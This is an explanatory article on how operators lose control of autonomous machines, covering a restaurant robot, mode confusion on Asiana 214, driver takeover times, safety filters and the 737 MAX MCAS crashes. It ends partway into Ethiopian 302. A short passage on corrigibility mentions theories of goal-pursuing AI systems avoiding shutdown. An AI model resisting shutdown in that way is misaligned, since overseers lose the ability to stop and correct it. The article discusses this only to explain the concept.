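# How operators lose control of autonomous machines: modes, overrides, lost links and shutdown

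## Who can command an autonomous machine, and through what

An autonomous machine is a robot, vehicle or aircraft whose software decides, moment to moment, how it moves. People still start it, send it places, correct it and switch it off. Its operator is whoever is directing it at a given time, whether or not they own it, and whether they are beside it or in a control room in another city. An operator has authority over the machine if they can give a command that the machine receives, accepts and carries out in time to matter.

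An operator can lose control of a machine because it has switched to a mode in which the same button does something else, the radio link has dropped, an automatic safety function has overridden the operator's commands, or someone else is giving it instructions. Most recorded cases result from faults, poor interfaces or overloaded staff. On video, these cases can look like a machine working against its operator, which is a different problem.

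### The restaurant robot in Cupertino

A humanoid robot that greets and entertains guests at a branch of the Chinese hot pot chain Haidilao in Cupertino, California, was dancing beside a table when its hands hit the tableware and sent chopsticks and sauce flying. A video of the incident was a few weeks old when news outlets picked it up in March 2026. One employee grabbed the robot from behind while trying to open its control app, two more came to help, and all three had to keep ducking its arms (Ngo 2026, *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware at Haidilao*). KTVU reported in *Dancing robot won't stop routine at Cupertino hot pot restaurant* that the robot kept marching in place while they held it, until it froze mid-move. An employee said the damage was a few spilled sauces.

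An employee told The Mercury News that the robot had been doing its normal routine when someone accidentally started a more vigorous one. The Daily Beast relayed the explanation that someone had "pressed the 'crazy dance' in a tight space" in *Restaurant Staff Struggle to Restrain Dancing Robot Causing Dining Room Chaos*. Haidilao told NBC News that the robot was closer to the table than usual at a guest's request, and that the lack of space affected its movement, according to Min (2026), in *Dancing robot performance goes awry, sending plates and chopsticks flying*. The company also denied that the robot was malfunctioning or out of control and said its movements were preprogrammed, eWeek reported in *Dancing Robot Goes Haywire at California Restaurant, Sends Plates and Food Flying*.

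These accounts are compatible. The first explains why the robot was flailing and the second why there was a table within reach. Haidilao has an obvious interest in denying a malfunction, but the employee didn't describe one either. The claim of a technical fault comes from early coverage such as NDTV's *Dancing Robot Suddenly Glitches, Shocking Diners In California*, which also said the robot appeared to ignore commands. Neither the employee nor the company described that. ABC7 News, in *Dancing robot restrained by staff at Cupertino restaurant after causing chaos* (2026), reported that an employee had apparently ordered the high-energy act, which goes slightly beyond the evidence because the employee had said only that "someone" did.

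Other details are viewers' interpretations of the footage. TechSpot wrote that the worker with the phone was "apparently" looking for controls, while The Daily Beast described the staff as fumbling with a remote control. Reports also offer only guesses about whether the robot had an emergency stop. This is a dedicated function that a person triggers to halt hazardous motion, and it takes priority over all other commands. The American Bazaar, citing TechCrunch, wrote that the robot looked like an X2, made by the Shanghai firm AgiBot, and might have a kill switch the staff did not know how to use. Joanna Stern, a technology analyst at NBC News, made a similar guess, according to HotNews.ro's *Un robot umanoid a scăpat de sub control într-un restaurant chinezesc*.

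If the robot was an X2, it had an emergency stop. According to AgiBot's 2025 user manual, an operator can trigger it by pressing three buttons together on a handheld game controller, or by tapping a button in the phone app and then confirming. Either way, every joint goes limp and the robot, which weighs about 35 kg, sinks to the floor. The robot in the video instead froze in mid-pose. The staff may have found another command, such as the X2's "standing preparation" mode, which locks the joints where they are, or the robot may have been a different model.

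A Reddit user quoted by TechSpot asked why the robot had no big red power button on its back. The X2 does have a power button there, on the battery, but turning the robot off takes a short press followed by a hold of about five seconds, which is difficult while it is dancing. Other robots have better stop controls. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* shows a push button on the rear of its RBQ robot, and AgiBot, which makes the X2, tells users of its G2 model to check that the emergency stop button works before they use the robot.

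### The layers between a command and a movement

A command to a robot passes through several layers before anything moves, and its effect depends on where it enters.

The task planner chooses what the robot does next, such as greeting a guest, playing a dance or walking to the door. In a simple entertainment robot, it may be little more than a menu of stored routines. The motion controller turns the chosen task into joint movements many times a second and keeps the body upright. The safety controller monitors for stop requests and for conditions outside set limits, and it can override the other two. The RBQ, for instance, may stop or cut motor power by itself when it detects a fall or a low battery. All three controllers depend on the power supply. Products don't always separate these functions fully. AgiBot lists two computers in the standard X2, one for motion control and one for interaction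 with people.

A stop sent to the planner ends the dance but leaves the robot standing and balancing. A stop sent to the motion controller may lock the joints or let them go limp. Cutting the power disables everything, including balance. Machine-safety standards similarly classify stops by whether power goes off at once or only after the motion has ended.

The layers also have modes, which are states of the machine that determine how it behaves and what each command means. On the X2, a command to wave works in "stable standing" mode but not in walking mode, because the robot needs to keep its balance. In standing preparation mode, no body movement is available. An operator who is wrong about the mode can therefore press the correct button and get no response, or a different one from what they intended.

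Control layers also explain the most alarming part of the Cupertino video, which was captioned "Three people couldn't hold it back!" A walking robot's motion controller corrects for pushes, whatever their reason. AgiBot says that when something disturbs the X2's joints in stable standing mode, the robot resists strongly and returns to its posture. If the restaurant's robot worked in a similar way, its balance software was counteracting the staff's efforts to restrain it. AgiBot forbids users to intervene by hand until the robot has stopped completely and its power is off, so a person without the remote or the app has very few options.

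### People with a claim to give commands

An **owner** has the legal right to decide what the machine is for, but may be far from it. Leasing separates them further. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai launches nation's first open robot leasing platform* (2025) describes a service, Qingtian Zu, that rents out robots with their programming and, if the client wants, people to operate them. Its first major client was Haidilao, for selected restaurants over the Spring Festival holiday. The arrangement shows how a robot in a restaurant can belong to one company, entertain another's customers and take its commands from a contractor, though nobody has reported that the Cupertino robot was leased.

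The **operator** is the person who has, or should have, the working controls. In the Cupertino case it is hard to say who that was, because one person started the dance and another may have been holding the robot by the time someone needed to control it.

A **passenger** rides inside the machine and is exposed to the consequences of what it does, often with no control beyond a request to pull over. A **bystander** is physically in the machine's way and usually has no control over it. Bystanders can influence a machine through its operator, as the Haidilao guest did by asking for the robot to come closer.

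**Police** can legally give orders that an autonomous machine may have no way to receive. TechSpot reports that officers in Macau escorted a robot away after it startled an elderly woman. Leading a machine away is less practical with a car than with a small robot.

The **manufacturer** is the easiest to forget because it sets its commands before anyone operates the machine. It writes the software, decides which controls exist and which takes priority when they conflict, and can often change all of this later with an update.

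### Four things a person may want the machine to do

Controlling an autonomous machine involves at least four different commands, and a machine may be built to accept some of them but not others.

- **Stop**: cease the hazardous motion.
- **Redirect**: carry on with the task, but elsewhere or otherwise. In Cupertino this would have meant dancing a metre further from the table.
- **Take over**: hand the movement itself to a person, who then steers with sticks, pedals or a wheel.
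- **Change the goal**: drop the present task for another, such as the gentler greeting routine.

A stop is the most urgent of the four commands and in principle the simplest, because the machine doesn't need to understand the situation to carry it out. It is not always the safest, since a stopped aircraft falls and a stopped car may be on a railway crossing. Taking over is the most demanding for the person, who must know what the machine is doing before they can do it better. Any of the four commands would have saved the sauces if it had been given early enough.

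### Five conditions for a command to work

Every command depends on five things going right. If any one of them fails, the operator has no authority at that moment.

1. **The person notices** that the machine needs a command. The Haidilao staff did, quickly. The dance was loud and happened in front of them, an advantage that someone supervising several vehicles by camera doesn't have.
2. **The person can reach the control.** This includes knowing that it exists and how it works, and having a free hand.
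3. **The signal arrives.** The X2 pairs with its handheld controller over Bluetooth and with the app over Wi-Fi, and AgiBot warns that a controller with a low battery may fail to switch modes. No account from Cupertino mentions a lost connection.
4. **The machine accepts the command.** Software may reject it because the mode is wrong, because the sender lacks permission or because another source ranks higher. On the X2 the three-button stop works from every mode, which is good design. NDTV's remark about ignored commands is the only hint of a failure here, and it was an impression from the video.
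5. **The body can carry it out in time.** Mass and speed set a limit that no interface can remove: Rainbow Robotics tells users to allow up to about a metre for the RBQ to stop on flat ground, and more on slopes.

The second condition appears to have failed at Haidilao, where the staff had a way to stop the robot but not one they could use while holding on to it. KTVU reported that they eventually deactivated it, but the worker had to restrain a moving machine and work a phone at the same time. On an X2, she would have had to open the app, find the emergency stop and confirm it. The confirmation helps prevent accidental stops, which drop the robot on the floor, but it takes time in an emergency. According to the Fox Business article *Restaurant robot goes haywire, sends tableware flying*, the robot carried on for another minute.

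This diagnosis could be wrong, because nobody has published the robot's logs. If they showed that the worker opened the app at once and found it disconnected, the failure would belong under the third condition. If they showed that she pressed stop and the robot kept dancing, it would belong under the fourth, and the company's denial of a malfunction would be less credible.

The fifth condition was already unlikely to be met before anyone reached for a phone. AgiBot tells users to keep at least a metre clear around an X2 while it plays a stored performance. That gap gives people time to respond, and a robot beside a dining table doesn't have it. The chopsticks were already on the floor when the staff arrived, so even an ideal button would have prevented only what happened in the minute that followed.

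### Authority overridden, authority lost, and resistance

An override is a command or automatic function that takes precedence over whatever is controlling the machine. The X2 has a fixed ranking in which the handheld remote takes precedence over the app, and the app over voice commands. If one employee drives the robot forward with the remote while another tries to walk it back from the app, the remote overrides the app, even though the app's command arrived. Overrides are often desirable, as when an emergency stop interrupts a dance routine.

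An operator loses authority over a machine when no command reaches it, because the link is dead, the control is out of reach or the operator has not noticed the problem. This seems to have happened for about a minute in Cupertino. The machine was still following an earlier instruction to dance, and no rival command outranked the staff.

The two problems need different remedies. If the wrong command takes priority, somebody has to change the ranking of commands or explain it to the people involved. If an operator can't get a command to the machine, the remedy is a better link, more staff, or a button on the robot's back. Fixing one problem doesn't fix the other. For example, a better ranking doesn't help an employee who can't find the app.

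A machine resists if it receives a command to stop and acts to prevent or evade it. Two terms from AI safety research help distinguish resistance from ordinary failures of control.

Corrigibility is a system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating the people who attempt it. A corrigible drone remains corrigible if its radio fails, even though nobody can then command it.

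A system is interruptible if people can pause, redirect or stop it at any point. This depends on its buttons, communication links and body as well as its software, so even a machine with no goals can fail to be interruptible.

In a companion to the Singapore Consensus, an international statement of AI safety research priorities, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list ten principles for managing AI agents, meaning software that acts on its own. Interruptibility and human oversight are separate principles on the list. The separation also makes sense for robots, since the Haidilao staff were watching closely and still could not interrupt the robot.

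According to the available accounts, the Cupertino robot was hard to interrupt, but its corrigibility was not at issue. A preprogrammed dance includes no prediction of what will happen if someone stops it, so nothing in it could lead the robot to avoid being stopped. Theories of why a machine might avoid shutdown assume a system that pursues a goal and can predict that being stopped would interfere with that goal.

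## Mode changes the operator misses, and control handed back too late

At Haidilao, somebody selected the wrong dance. A machine can also change mode without a command. If the operator misses the change, their next command reaches a machine in a different state from the one they expect. Human-factors researchers call this mode confusion. In a related failure, the machine signals the change by handing control back to a person, but too late for them to use it.

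### How a mode changes without an order

A timer can change the mode. Many devices go into standby after a few minutes without input, and the next button press wakes them instead of performing its usual function. A sensor reading that crosses a threshold can also change the mode, as with the RBQ's low-battery cutoff.

A mode change is harder to spot when it is a side effect of another command. For example, touching the brake slows a car and also switches off cruise control. This rarely causes trouble because nearly everyone who uses cruise control knows about it.

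Designers reasonably give one input several meanings, because a machine with twelve functions and four buttons has to reuse the buttons. But the operator must then keep track of the mode, often while doing something more pressing.

### Degani and Heymann's method

In *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (2002), NASA researcher Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann, a computer scientist at the Technion in Israel, described a four-step method for finding these traps on paper.

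1. Draw the machine as a state diagram. Each mode is a box, and each arrow is an event that moves the machine from one mode to another. Timers and sensor thresholds get arrows too.
2. Draw a second diagram of the machine as the operator understands it, using the manual, the training course or interviews.
3. Start both diagrams in the same mode and run them together. A button press moves both. An event that the operator doesn't know about or can't perceive moves only the first.
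4. List every pair of states that can occur, and look for pairs in which the operator expects one response and the machine will give another.

The two diagrams can differ in detail. An operator can ignore most of a machine's internal states, as long as the states they lump together behave alike for the task at hand.

Suppose a security robot has three modes. In Parked, it stands with its brakes on. In Follow, it trails the guard who carries its remote. In Patrol, it drives a loop around the building until somebody stops it. The remote has two buttons, Go and Stop. To save the battery, the robot switches itself from Follow to Parked after standing still for a minute.

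| Robot's mode | Go | Stop | A minute standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked | Follow | Parked | Parked |
| Follow | Patrol | Parked | Parked |
| Patrol | Patrol | Parked | Does not arise |

The guard's mental model is the same table without the last column, because nobody told her about the timer. She sets out with the robot, stops for two minutes to talk to a colleague, and then decides to send the robot on patrol.

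| Event | Robot's actual mode | Mode the guard has in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Start of shift | Parked | Parked |
| She presses Go | Follow | Follow |
| She stands talking | Parked | Follow |
| She presses Go | Follow | Patrol |

The robot will now follow her, including towards the stairs, but she thinks it is leaving on its rounds. Nothing has broken, and a log would show that the robot carried out every command. She had little chance of noticing the change, because a robot in Follow looks just like a parked one when the guard beside it is standing still.

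Three modes and three beliefs make nine possible pairs. Working through every sequence of events shows that six of them can occur, and that the guard is wrong about the mode in three of those six. In two of those three, the robot is parked without her knowing it, and pressing Go puts it in Follow when she expects Patrol. In the third, the robot is in Follow while she believes it is in Patrol, and pressing Go happens to put it in Patrol. Stop always parks the robot and makes her belief about the mode correct again, so a guard who is unsure should press Stop and start again.

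The diagrams also let a designer compare fixes. A light that shows the mode would help if the guard looked at it before pressing Go. Separate buttons for Follow and Patrol, each selecting its mode whatever mode the robot was in, would help even if she didn't look. She might still walk off and find that the robot had stayed behind, but the buttons would always do what she expected.

Real machines have too many pairs to check by hand. *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, by Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, reviews research that checks them with formal verification, which proves mathematically whether a model of a system has some property. The proof covers only the model, so if real guards believe something that nobody wrote into the second diagram, the search won't find the resulting trap. It also doesn't show how often people will fall into the traps it does find.

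### Asiana Flight 214

On July 6, 2013, a Boeing 777 arriving from Seoul struck a seawall at San Francisco International Airport, and three of its 291 passengers died. The main issue was the autothrottle, which moves the engines' thrust levers automatically. In its speed mode, it adjusts power to hold the airspeed the pilots have selected.

The NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, a summary by the US accident investigators, reports that the crew had accepted an instruction to keep up 180 knots until five nautical miles from the runway. By that point the aircraft was well above the normal 3° descent path. To get down faster, the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode called "flight level change". This mode takes the aircraft to the altitude the crew has set, which was then above them, so the aircraft began to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back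 to idle.

That stopped the climb, but it also switched the autothrottle to HOLD, a mode that does not control airspeed. Neither pilot noticed, nor did the observer in the cockpit.

The autothrottle's HOLD mode exists for convenience. Roger Cox, the NTSB investigator who led the study of how the crew operated the aircraft, explained that pilots of older models had to disengage the autothrottle to change thrust temporarily, whereas the newer design lets them move the levers. Cox also described a "wake-up" function that automatically restores speed control, except when the autothrottle is in HOLD. A pilot who had heard of the function but not the exception would predict the autothrottle's behavior correctly nearly all the time, but would wrongly expect it to restore speed control in HOLD.

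The pilot flying told investigators he was "astonished" when the autothrottle didn't maintain speed, FlightGlobal reported. He had believed it was "always working", even in HOLD, although classmates recalled an instructor warning them about this, according to UPI's *NTSB* (2013). He had nearly 9,800 flying hours but only 43 on the 777, ABC7 News' *NTSB releases final report on Asiana Airlines crash* noted. Inexperience with the 777 only partly explains his misunderstanding. NTSB board member Robert Sumwalt said other 777 and 787 pilots had shown a similar lack of understanding.

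At first, the airspeed display was consistent with the crew's mistaken belief that the autothrottle was working. The aircraft was slowing towards its approach speed of 137 knots, and reached exactly that speed at 500 feet. But the engines were still at idle, and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute when it needed about 700. Under Asiana's procedures, those two signs should have prompted the crew to abandon the landing. The airspeed then fell below 137 knots.

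The crew also came close to resetting the autothrottle by accident. Each pilot has a flight director, which displays steering guidance and has its own switch. With the autopilot off, switching off both flight directors returns the autothrottle to speed mode, according to the slides in the NTSB's *Operational Factors*. Asiana pilots had an informal habit of turning both off before switching one back on, but they did this on circling approaches, not visual ones like this. Boeing's 777 manuals didn't mention the habit. On Flight 214, the pilot flying called for "flight director off", but the two switches were never off at the same time.

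The crew realised at about 200 feet that they were too low and too slow. The instructor monitoring the approach called "speed" and added full power at 90 feet and 110 knots, but by then the aircraft couldn't climb away. NTSB investigator William Bramble said that a working autothrottle would probably have added power about 20 seconds before impact and "might have prevented the accident". ABC7 News overstated this by reporting that the crew would have landed safely.

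The NTSB determined that the probable cause was that the crew mismanaged the descent, unintentionally deactivated speed control, monitored the airspeed poorly and were late to abandon the landing. It listed fatigue and the complexity of the autothrottle and flight director systems as contributing factors. It also found that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described these systems inadequately, which made a mode error more likely.

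Asiana wanted more of the blame placed on the aircraft, arguing that the autothrottle should have maintained speed in HOLD. KQED reported that US and European regulators had already warned Boeing about the problem. Boeing replied that "numerous cues", visual and tactile, had alerted the crew, according to AIN (2014).

Boeing is right that the information was available. But three people in the cockpit missed the mode change, and fatigue on one flight can't explain why pilots elsewhere had the same misconception. The NTSB's division of responsibility seems fair, though it seems to put slightly too little blame on the design. The pilots were relying on the autothrottle to adjust the thrust, and it left the thrust unchanged. On the Boeing 737 MAX, by contrast, an automatic function acted against the pilots' inputs.

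### How long a driver needs to take over

In a car, the dangerous transfer of control is usually from machine to person. How much warning the driver can expect depends on the level of automation. A level 2 system steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver must keep watching the road and be ready to take over at any moment. With a level 3 system, the driver may attend to something else until the car signals them to take over.

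The simpler of two ways to time a takeover is to measure from the alert to the driver's first action, such as touching the wheel or pressing the brake. The averages look reassuring. TechNode's *Five key facts about a dramatic Xiaomi EV crash that kills three* (2025) cites the US road safety regulator's average of 2.3 seconds for an urgent alert with no actual hazard outside. Zhang, de Winter, Varotto and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* and found an average of about 2.7 seconds, with results ranging from under one second to almost 20.

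Much of that spread comes from how rushed the drivers are. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), drivers in a simulator took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control when there was no emergency. People can react faster when they have to, but they may grab the wheel before they understand the traffic.

The second measure runs until the driver is steering steadily again. In another simulator study, *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson, Lai and colleagues found that this took 35 to 40 seconds, whether the automation switched off on a fixed schedule or because the driver had been looking away. At 116 km/h, a car covers more than a kilometre in that time. Volunteers in a simulator may behave differently from tired drivers on a motorway, but the gap between the two measures is too large to be an effect of the simulator.

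UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157*, the international rule for automated lane keeping at level 3, gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond to a takeover request before the car starts a manoeuvre to stop, unless the car has a severe fault. In the meantime, the car keeps driving and has to deal with any sudden hazard itself. Chinese government guidelines published in September 2024 also suggest at least ten seconds between the warning and the driver taking back control, according to TechNode.

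Ten seconds is well over the average first response time but far less than drivers need to steady their steering. The distance a car can travel in that time has also increased. The original regulation limited automated lane keeping to 60 km/h, at which a car travels 167 metres in ten seconds. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), later amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h. At that speed, a car travels 361 metres in ten seconds.

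### The Xiaomi SU7 crash of March 2025

On the night of March 29, 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car hit a concrete barrier on an expressway near Tongling, in China's Anhui province, killing all three occupants. The car was using Navigate on Autopilot, a level 2 system, and had reached a stretch where roadworks diverted traffic into the opposite carriageway. Zhu's *Xiaomi SU7 electric vehicle crash in Anhui leaves 3 dead* reproduces the timeline that Xiaomi published.

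| Time | What Xiaomi reported |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | Driver-assistance system active, speed 116 km/h |
| 22:28:17 | Mild distraction alert |
| 22:36:48 | Warning to hold the steering wheel |
| 22:44:24 | "Obstacle ahead" warning, car begins to slow |
| 22:44:25 | Driver takes over, steers left by about 22°, brake pedal at 31% |
| 22:44:26 | Steers right by about 1°, brake pedal at 38% |
| 22:44:26–28 | Car hits the barrier |

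Xiaomi estimated the impact speed at 97 km/h. Carscoops described this as the last speed reported before the collision, so the actual speed may have been slightly different.

All of these numbers come from the company, which had an interest in how they looked. Lew (2025) reported in *Xiaomi shares fall after reports of deadly SU7 car crash* that police had opened an investigation. But Chinese authorities don't usually make accident findings public, according to *Locked doors trapped driver in fatal 2025 Xiaomi Corp crash*, a Hindustan Times article about a different SU7 accident.

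The timeline puts the impact two to four seconds after the warning, and most news reports said two or three. KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* estimated that the barrier was between 60 and 130 metres away when the system detected it. At 116 km/h, a car travels 32 metres every second and needs roughly another 65 metres to stop under hard braking on a dry road. A driver who braked hard one second after the warning would have needed about 97 metres to stop. She could have stopped in time if the barrier was 130 metres away, but would still have hit it at nearly 90 km/h if it was 60 metres away.

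The driver responded within about a second, much faster than the 2.3-second average. Engineers quoted by KrASIA criticised what she did next, saying that steering so sharply at that speed could cause a skid. The article put hard braking at about 60% of pedal pressure, well above what she applied. These criticisms may be technically correct, but she had not yet had time to work out what was in front of her, even though her hands were on the controls. This would count as a very good takeover in a study that measured only how quickly drivers first touched the wheel.

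She had also gone nearly eight minutes without an alert. According to TechNode, Xiaomi said she was slightly distracted and had her hands off the wheel for some of that time, but it didn't disclose for how long. As the driver of a level 2 car, she was supposed to be watching the road. That duty may settle her legal responsibility, but it's a poor basis for designing the car, because people learn to stop watching when the system drives without trouble for long stretches.

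The car couldn't have given her ten seconds' warning anyway. At 116 km/h, it travels 322 metres in that time. An industry insider told KrASIA that camera-based systems of this type detect objects up to about 100 metres away on a highway and become much less reliable beyond 60 metres. The car would cover those distances in 3.1 and 1.9 seconds. To warn her earlier, it would have needed longer-range sensors, advance notice of the roadworks from a map, or a lower speed.

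### Whether clearer displays would help

After cases like these, people often ask for larger mode labels and louder alarms, which can help when there is still time to act. Asiana wanted an audible low-speed alert on the 777 because the existing one hadn't left enough time to recover during an approach to landing. The UNECE text of Regulation 157 sensibly requires the car to suspend any screen the driver is using for something else as soon as it requests a takeover, so a driver watching a film is unlikely to miss the request.

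The crashes of 2025 are harder to blame on the display. The SU7 driver received a warning in plain words and acted on it almost at once, so a clearer one could have saved her only a fraction of a second. In September 2025, China's market regulator announced a recall of 116,887 SU7s, to be fixed with a software update, over how the driver-assistance system recognised, warned about and handled certain extreme situations, according to Yicai Global's *Xiaomi Auto to Recall Third of Delivered SU7 Amid ADAS Safety Risks*. The recall doesn't establish what caused the Tongling crash, but it covered recognition and handling as well as warnings, and a car can't warn its driver about a barrier it hasn't detected.

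A second crash that year is an even clearer test, although the details come from a single news report, Internet Info Agency's *Changan Qiyuan A07 Crash Kills Three* (2026). A Changan car ran into the back of a truck in Jiangxi province on October 2, killing three people. The driver had switched on the assistance system at 3:59:34 a.m. and had both hands off the wheel by 4:00:00. Investigators blamed distracted driving and the illegally parked truck. The driver had just selected the mode and presumably knew what it was, so a better mode display would not have given them any new information.

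A display corrects an operator's false belief about the mode if the operator looks at it and has time to respond. It doesn't extend the range of a sensor or keep a bored operator alert. Changes to the machine itself are more dependable because they work even when the operator has missed something. Examples include buttons that do the same thing in every mode and a car that slows down until it can stop within the range of its sensors.

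Regulators are moving towards cars that never need a human to take over. A UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on June 24, 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It is not yet in force because governments have six months to object to the draft, which the United Nations (2026) received in late July and then circulated. Cars that depend on a human to step in will stay on the road for years. The FIA, which represents motoring clubs, warned regulators in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* not to underestimate the demands on people who must supervise these systems.

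## Protective functions that overrule the operator

Asiana 214's autothrottle left the engines at idle when the pilots expected it to add power. Protective functions instead intervene when the operator expects to be in control, blocking or changing commands that would put the machine in danger. One has saved at least a dozen fighter pilots. Another, meant to help pilots handle an airliner, contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

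### Hard limits and soft limits

Flight envelope protection keeps an aircraft within safe speeds, angles and loads. Automatic emergency braking slows a car when its sensors detect an obstacle and the driver hasn't reacted. Ground-collision avoidance pulls an aircraft up before it hits terrain. A geofence is a boundary on a digital map that a drone's software stops it from crossing.

An operator can't exceed a hard limit by pushing harder on the controls. In normal operation, a modern Airbus airliner won't bank beyond 67°, even if the pilot holds the sidestick all the way over. A soft limit resists the operator but yields to extra force. On the Boeing 777, the control wheel pushes back once the aircraft banks past about 35°, but the pilot can overpower it and keep rolling. Automatic braking is usually soft too, because the driver can cancel it by pressing the accelerator hard.

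Hard limits are useful in a panic. A pilot about to hit a mountain can pull the stick all the way back and get the steepest climb the aircraft can safely manage, without having to judge how close it is to a stall. Soft limits are better if the sensors are wrong, or if the operator has a reason for the command that the designers never considered.

### The mathematics of a safety filter

A safety filter is a general method for enforcing such limits. *Inverse Optimal Safety Filters* (2021) describes a three-layer arrangement in which an operator sets targets, a nominal controller pursues them without regard to danger, and the filter alters the controller's output when necessary. Only the filter's designer knows where the boundary is, so the operator may unknowingly ask for something unsafe.

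The designer starts with a function *h* that measures the safety margin. It is positive when the machine is safe, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. Many times a second, the filter then solves a small optimisation problem, given here in the form used by *Safe Navigation under Uncertain Obstacle Dynamics using Control Barrier Functions* (2026):

minimise ½‖*u* − *u*₀‖² subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*α*(*h*)

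Here *u*₀ is the requested command and *u* is the one the machine will carry out. The function *α* is zero when *h* is zero and increases with *h*. The filter picks the command closest to *u*₀ that keeps the margin from shrinking faster than a limit set by *α*, which is high far from the boundary and falls to zero at it. If a command that meets this limit exists at every safe state, *h* is called a control barrier function.

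Suppose a robot must stay at least 1 m from a wall. Its margin *h* is the distance minus 1 m, and the designer sets *α*(*h*) to 0.5 per second times *h*. Driving towards the wall at speed *v* shrinks the margin at rate *v*, so the rule becomes:

*v* ≤ 0.5 × (distance − 1)

At 3 m from the wall, the robot's speed limit is 1 m/s. An operator can still drive it at 0.6 m/s, but a request for 2 m/s produces only 1 m/s. If the operator keeps requesting 2 m/s, the robot slows as it approaches the wall.

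| Time | Distance from wall | Speed allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 3.00 m | 1.00 m/s |
| 2 s | 1.74 m | 0.37 m/s |
| 4 s | 1.27 m | 0.14 m/s |
| 6 s | 1.10 m | 0.05 m/s |

In theory the robot never quite reaches the 1 m line. The designer sets how early the filter steps in by changing the rate. At 2 per second instead of 0.5, the operator would get the full 2 m/s until the robot was 2 m from the wall, but the robot would then have to brake eight times as hard. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) proposes an industrial filter with a single setting for this trade-off, because some existing filters typically intervene only at the boundary.

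### How a correct filter can still fail

The guarantee applies to the measured margin. If a faulty sensor reads 1 m while the robot is really 3 m away, *h* is zero and the filter blocks all forward motion, though the operator can still back away. If the sensor reads 0.5 m, the allowed speed is −0.25 m/s, so the robot reverses even though the operator is commanding it forward. Overestimating the distance is worse, because a false reading of 5 m lets the robot drive at 2 m/s towards a wall it is about to hit.

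The wall example assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. A heavier robot moving at 4 m/s that can brake at 2 m/s² needs 4 m to stop. If it first detects the wall from 3 m away, no command can prevent a collision. For one class of systems, *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to calculate in advance the states from which a machine can follow the safety rules within its actuator limits.

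Adding rules makes conflicts between them more likely. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (2026) uses a filter in a system that a person and a machine control together. Two of the filter's constraints keep workload within bounds, and a third keeps the system close to a baseline path. Its guarantee therefore depends on proving that there is always a command that satisfies all three.

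A filter can also leave a machine safe but stuck. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) warns that filters can create unwanted resting points, some of them stable enough that the machine drifts back after a nudge. For example, a robot with a pillar between it and its destination may stop in front of the pillar and appear to the operator to be ignoring an order. The filter blocks every small step forward, and the controller never commands a detour.

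### Lion Air Flight 610

On two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) acted against the pilots because of a false reading. A robot that backs away from a wall that isn't there is a milder case of the same problem. MCAS was not strictly a safety filter, because it added its own commands instead of editing the pilots'.

Boeing fitted the MAX with larger engines, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. MCAS compensated by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) was too high. According to *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report on Lion Air 610 by Indonesia's investigators, KNKT, Boeing also needed MCAS to make the MAX feel similar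 enough to earlier 737s that pilots wouldn't need simulator training.

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. When Flight 610 left Jakarta on October 29, 2018, the left sensor was reading about 21° higher than the right. Mechanics had installed the left sensor the day before, and KNKT concluded that a repair company had most likely miscalibrated it. The captain's control column began shaking at take-off to warn of a stall, and the two pilots' airspeed and altitude displays disagreed.

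The pilots could oppose MCAS in several ways:

- **Thumb switches** on the control wheels moved the stabiliser electrically and interrupted MCAS. But if the sensor still read high five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS started again.
- **Cutout switches** beside the thrust levers disconnected power from the stabiliser's motor. This stopped MCAS for good but also disabled the thumb switches.
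- **Hand wheels** then let the pilots move the stabiliser manually.

Pulling back on the column raised the nose but no longer stopped the stabiliser. On earlier 737s, pulling back interrupts automatic nose-down trim. Boeing disabled that protection while MCAS was active because MCAS was designed to work when a pilot was pulling back.

After the crew retracted the flaps for the second time, MCAS pushed the nose down 21 times in just over five minutes, by a count of KNKT's timeline. Each time, the crew used the thumb switches to bring it back up. The captain then handed control to the first officer, apparently without explaining how much he had been trimming. The first officer trimmed too briefly, and the stabiliser setting fell from 5.4 units to 0.3 in less than a minute. He was eventually pulling with 103 pounds of force, over the regulatory limit of 75, but the aircraft kept descending and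 crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

Each activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5°. Boeing's original limit was 0.6°, but flight tests showed that more movement was needed at low speed. The stabiliser could travel only 4.2° nose-down, so two uncorrected activations could take it to the end of its travel. The limit applied to each activation separately, and every press of the thumb switches allowed another activation.

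A different crew had survived the same fault on the same aircraft the previous evening. It took them 12 activations and about 3 minutes and 40 seconds to use the cutout switches, and they then flew on to Jakarta using the hand wheel. But the captain didn't report the uncommanded trim or the use of the switches, so the next crew had no warning. The manuals didn't mention MCAS either. KNKT criticised the accident crew's coordination and the first officer's handling, but it also said the design should not have allowed the situation to arise. The evidence supports both conclusions. It is bad design to depend on every crew finding the right switch within minutes while several other warnings are active.

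### Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302

Boeing responded to the Lion Air crash with a bulletin emphasising the cutout procedure. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 used the procedure on March 10, 2019, but still died when the aircraft crashed.

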